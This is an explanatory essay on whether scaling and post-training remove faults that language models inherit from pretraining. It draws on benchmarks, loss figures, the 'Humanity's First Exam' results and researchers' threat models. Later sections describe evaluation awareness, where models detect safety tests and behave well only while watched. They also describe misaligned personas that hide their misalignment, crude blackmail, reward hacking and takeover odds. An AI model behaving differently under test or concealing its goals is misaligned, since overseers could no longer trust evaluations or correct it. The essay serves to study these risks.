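Benchmark scores support the first premise, that language models have improved quickly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, was 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room left to rise.

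Something similar happened with trick questions. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) lists questions with a false assumption, such as "In what year did Germany win the Second World War?" The same researchers also used puzzles like the one about the notebook and the pen. In a version published in 2023, they reported that larger models fell for such traps more often, until ChatGPT, which mostly avoided them. ChatGPT avoided them even when it couldn't write out its reasoning, so its first guess must have improved too.

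Other failures that grew with model size have reversed with further scaling. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested these tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation as those in the contest. Only four tasks still got worse with scale, while performance on six others fell and then rose again.

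All these tests are public, so some of the improvement may come from models having seen the answers. That can't explain most of it, because models also do well on new problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of a university programming contest, and AI-assisted progress, checked by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

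### What better adaptation contributed

The second premise is harder to test, because developers usually improve pretraining and post-training together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models at roughly the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show that this shift caused the speedup.

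Better evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay in which Anthropic's chief science officer published the pretraining losses of the company's models, two weeks after OpenAI published its own. Two news reports on the essay, Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), present the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

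| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within each company. From GPT-4o to o3, the ability score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Most of o3's advantage must therefore come from later training and from the extra reasoning that this training taught it to do.

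That supports the second premise but makes the conclusion less certain. Two models with the same loss are about equally good at predicting human writing, including its mistakes. The loss is an average, so the models could still differ on any single mistake. But these figures give no reason to think that o3 started with a weaker tendency to answer "20 cents" than GPT-4o did. It may have learned to check its answers instead.

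The premise also fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November. The research group METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before. Some of the latest progress therefore probably comes from better pretraining. So did the improvement on the reversed scaling tasks, which Wei and colleagues got simply by using larger base models.

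Better pretraining may also make alignment training work better. Kaplan compared four Claude models that entered post-training as a group, using an automated audit that scored misaligned behaviour (lower is better). The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan regards this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test. Four models from one company also can't establish a trend. If the pattern holds, it would support the argument from progress, though part of the improvement would come from pretraining.

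### Failures that shrink without disappearing

Some failures come from the training loss itself, and these seem to fade more slowly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

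In 2024 the same group tested o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable than when it was improbable. The training had reduced the fault without removing it. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for the newest ones.

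In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in the same family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

The ordinary score is the share of right answers. A stricter score gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. If the model got question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, its strict score for the family is

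$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets 23 of 24 answers right on that family has an ordinary score of 96% but a strict score of 5/15, or 33%. The strict score is meant for work in which one mistake can spoil the result.

| Model | Ordinary score | Strict score | Strict score with low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
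| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 32.4% |

The five best models had ordinary scores of 96% to 98% and averaged 86% on the strict score. This doesn't show that they are less reliable than people, because Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how consistent people are. Human testers saw one question from each family and were right 90.8% of the time. A person who made random errors 9.2% of the time would have only about a 21% chance of answering 16 questions in a row correctly.

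Most of the failures came from unreliability rather than missing ability. The best models solved at least one question in every family, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing similar ones. Pass@k results show the same gap between rare and reliable success, but here it appears on tasks a child could do.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. People rarely miscount everyday objects, so models probably didn't learn these errors from human writing. The errors look more like the result of a weak skill, which better training on images might well strengthen.

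The same change had a much larger effect on questions about maths and symbols, where Carbon's strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Written reasoning had been suppressing errors on these questions, and they returned when the model did less of it. A company that turns down the reasoning effort to save money might see the same effect. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score didn't fall, but its low setting still used about 790 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with 29 for Carbon, so that setting hardly tests what Neon can do without reasoning.

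Only 8% of the wrong answers showed the kind of fault McCoy and colleagues described, in which the model missed a changed detail and so solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. That is less than 1% of all the answers from the 18 models, on questions chosen because earlier models had failed them. Another language model sorted the errors, so these shares are approximate. The pull towards familiar text still causes errors on short questions like these, but it has become a small problem.

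Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while they nearly always got the other three right. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic post-train their models separately, so the cause may be something they share, such as similar pretraining data or a similar way of processing images.

### Failures that nobody is looking for

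The main weakness of the argument from progress is that developers fix the failures they can see, so the failures that have disappeared aren't a fair sample of all failures.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, and existing tests can detect 60 of them. Training removes 54 of those and, by luck, 4 of the other 40. Detected faults fall from 60 to 6, a 90% improvement, but 42 faults remain, and existing tests can't detect 36 of them. We can infer little about those 36 from the trend in test results unless the training also improves things it wasn't aimed at.

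*Humanity's First Exam* gives some evidence that fast improvement extends to questions a model wasn't trained on. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting the questions. Most of the questions are still private, yet Claude's strict score rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic almost certainly didn't train on those exact questions, but it may have trained on similar ones, because the categories came from embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media, where every developer sees them.

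Old tests make models look better than they are, but tests built from recent failures have the opposite bias. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model failed it at least once, so their error rates are higher than in everyday use. A random sample of real conversations would avoid both problems, but graders would not recognise errors caused by the framing effect or other biases that they share.

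Some inherited tendencies may survive because no benchmark counts them as failures. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the examples that 105 models and a large group of people gave for categories such as "a fruit". On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's first answers. In the most extreme case, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. The gap was widest for categories that have a strong standard example in writing. Post-training may have widened it, since it tends to make a model's first choice more likely. But "oak" is a correct answer, so an accuracy score gives developers no reason to change how often models choose it.

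Progress on behaviour has also been less steady than progress on exams. OpenAI measures how often its models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. The rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 80% for o3 and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then fell to 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. New problems also keep appearing. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

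### Models that recognise tests

A falling count of behavioural faults may be misleading even when the test is good, because a model that recognises the test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a form of conditional misalignment in which the cue is the test itself.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the problem as a limit of fixed tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal the test. The UK AI Security Institute has separately warned policymakers that monitoring of AI models is advancing too slowly to keep up with the models.

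A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $m$ when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a fraction $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$m_{\text{test}} = (1-a)\,m$$

With $m$ at 5%, a model that suspects half the tests has a measured rate of 2.5%, and one that suspects 95% of them has a rate of 0.25%. This would look like a tenfold improvement, even though the second model behaves no better in real use.

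A model that says it might be in a test may not believe it, or may believe it and act the same way. It may also suspect a test during real work and behave well there too. The effect on test results depends on how much more often the model suspects a test during tests than during real work, and on how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. A high rate of suspicion therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding anything, but it makes a clean result weaker evidence.

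Developers have other ways to check. OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and runs audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. In November 2026 it agreed to let an outside group review its alignment tests for six weeks. The review will look at how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

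Evaluation awareness matters much less for mistakes than for tendencies. A model that can't count the r's in "strawberry" won't count them correctly just because it detects that it is being tested.

### Where researchers place the danger

Many of the researchers who know this progress best still expect serious problems, though few of them think pretraining will be the main source. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) gives odds for three ways training could produce a catastrophically misaligned model. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods.

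| Source of the danger | Odds given in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Has happened, but so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested yet |

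Hubinger lowered the first estimate because base models have remained predictors of text, without goals of their own, even after a great deal of scaling. The second danger is partly inherited, since the personas come from pretraining and reinforcement learning selects among them. At present, a misaligned model tends to act like an AI in a film, with crude blackmail that is easy to spot. A more capable model could more closely imitate how it expects a real superintelligent AI to act. If that earns more reward, training will favour this kind of persona, which could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

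Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned and expects developers to cope with any fault they can easily detect. But people could check every failure that developers have fixed so far, so he doesn't think those fixes show much about systems whose work is too complex for people to judge.

Kaplan also thinks the danger comes mainly from reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and intense training in even one with a badly designed reward can strengthen misaligned behaviour. He argues that limiting only pretraining could increase the danger, because developers would switch to smaller base models and train them harder with reinforcement learning.

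In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) considers generalisation the fundamental problem, because capable models will face situations unlike any in their training. He argues that rewarding good behaviour works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. He adds that a model built on the well-behaved characters in pretraining data can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to reach difficult goals if developers train it hard enough on them.

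Pachocki also worries about stronger pretraining because better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less by reading it. This concern has little to do with inherited faults. In November 2026 he proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other limits, and note that Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among the proposal's gaps.

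Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has long thought an AI takeover has a substantial probability, partly because of how AI systems are rewarded. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that training favours whatever scores well on goals people can measure, and that these goals may drift away from what people want.

Others think ordinary engineering may be enough. A commenter on Hubinger's Alignment Forum post, *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, argues that pretraining gives models a benign starting point and that reinforcement learning selects only weakly against it. If so, producing a dangerous agent would take more selection than developers are ever likely to apply. The commenter also disputes that the hard part of alignment is still untested, because today's very capable models don't behave like ruthless optimisers.

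The forum post *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* assumes that fine-tuning strengthens whatever inside the model produced the approved answer. It therefore suggests starting while the model is still too weak to scheme, and prompting it to play a kind character before training on its answers. Training would then strengthen the kindness that the model had learned from human writing. Later training in maths or coding should do no harm, because the model would be solving the problems in order to help. The post is tentative and recommends aiming for a model that accepts correction, since small errors in its idea of kindness could become dangerous in a very powerful system.

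One critic in the comments replies that training may strengthen something that only resembles kindness, such as saying whatever users will rate as kind. A model with either motive would give much the same answers in training and score equally well on today's tests, so even fast improvement in scores can't show which motive the training has strengthened. To find out, researchers would need situations in which being kind and seeming kind lead to different actions, and which the model doesn't recognise as tests.
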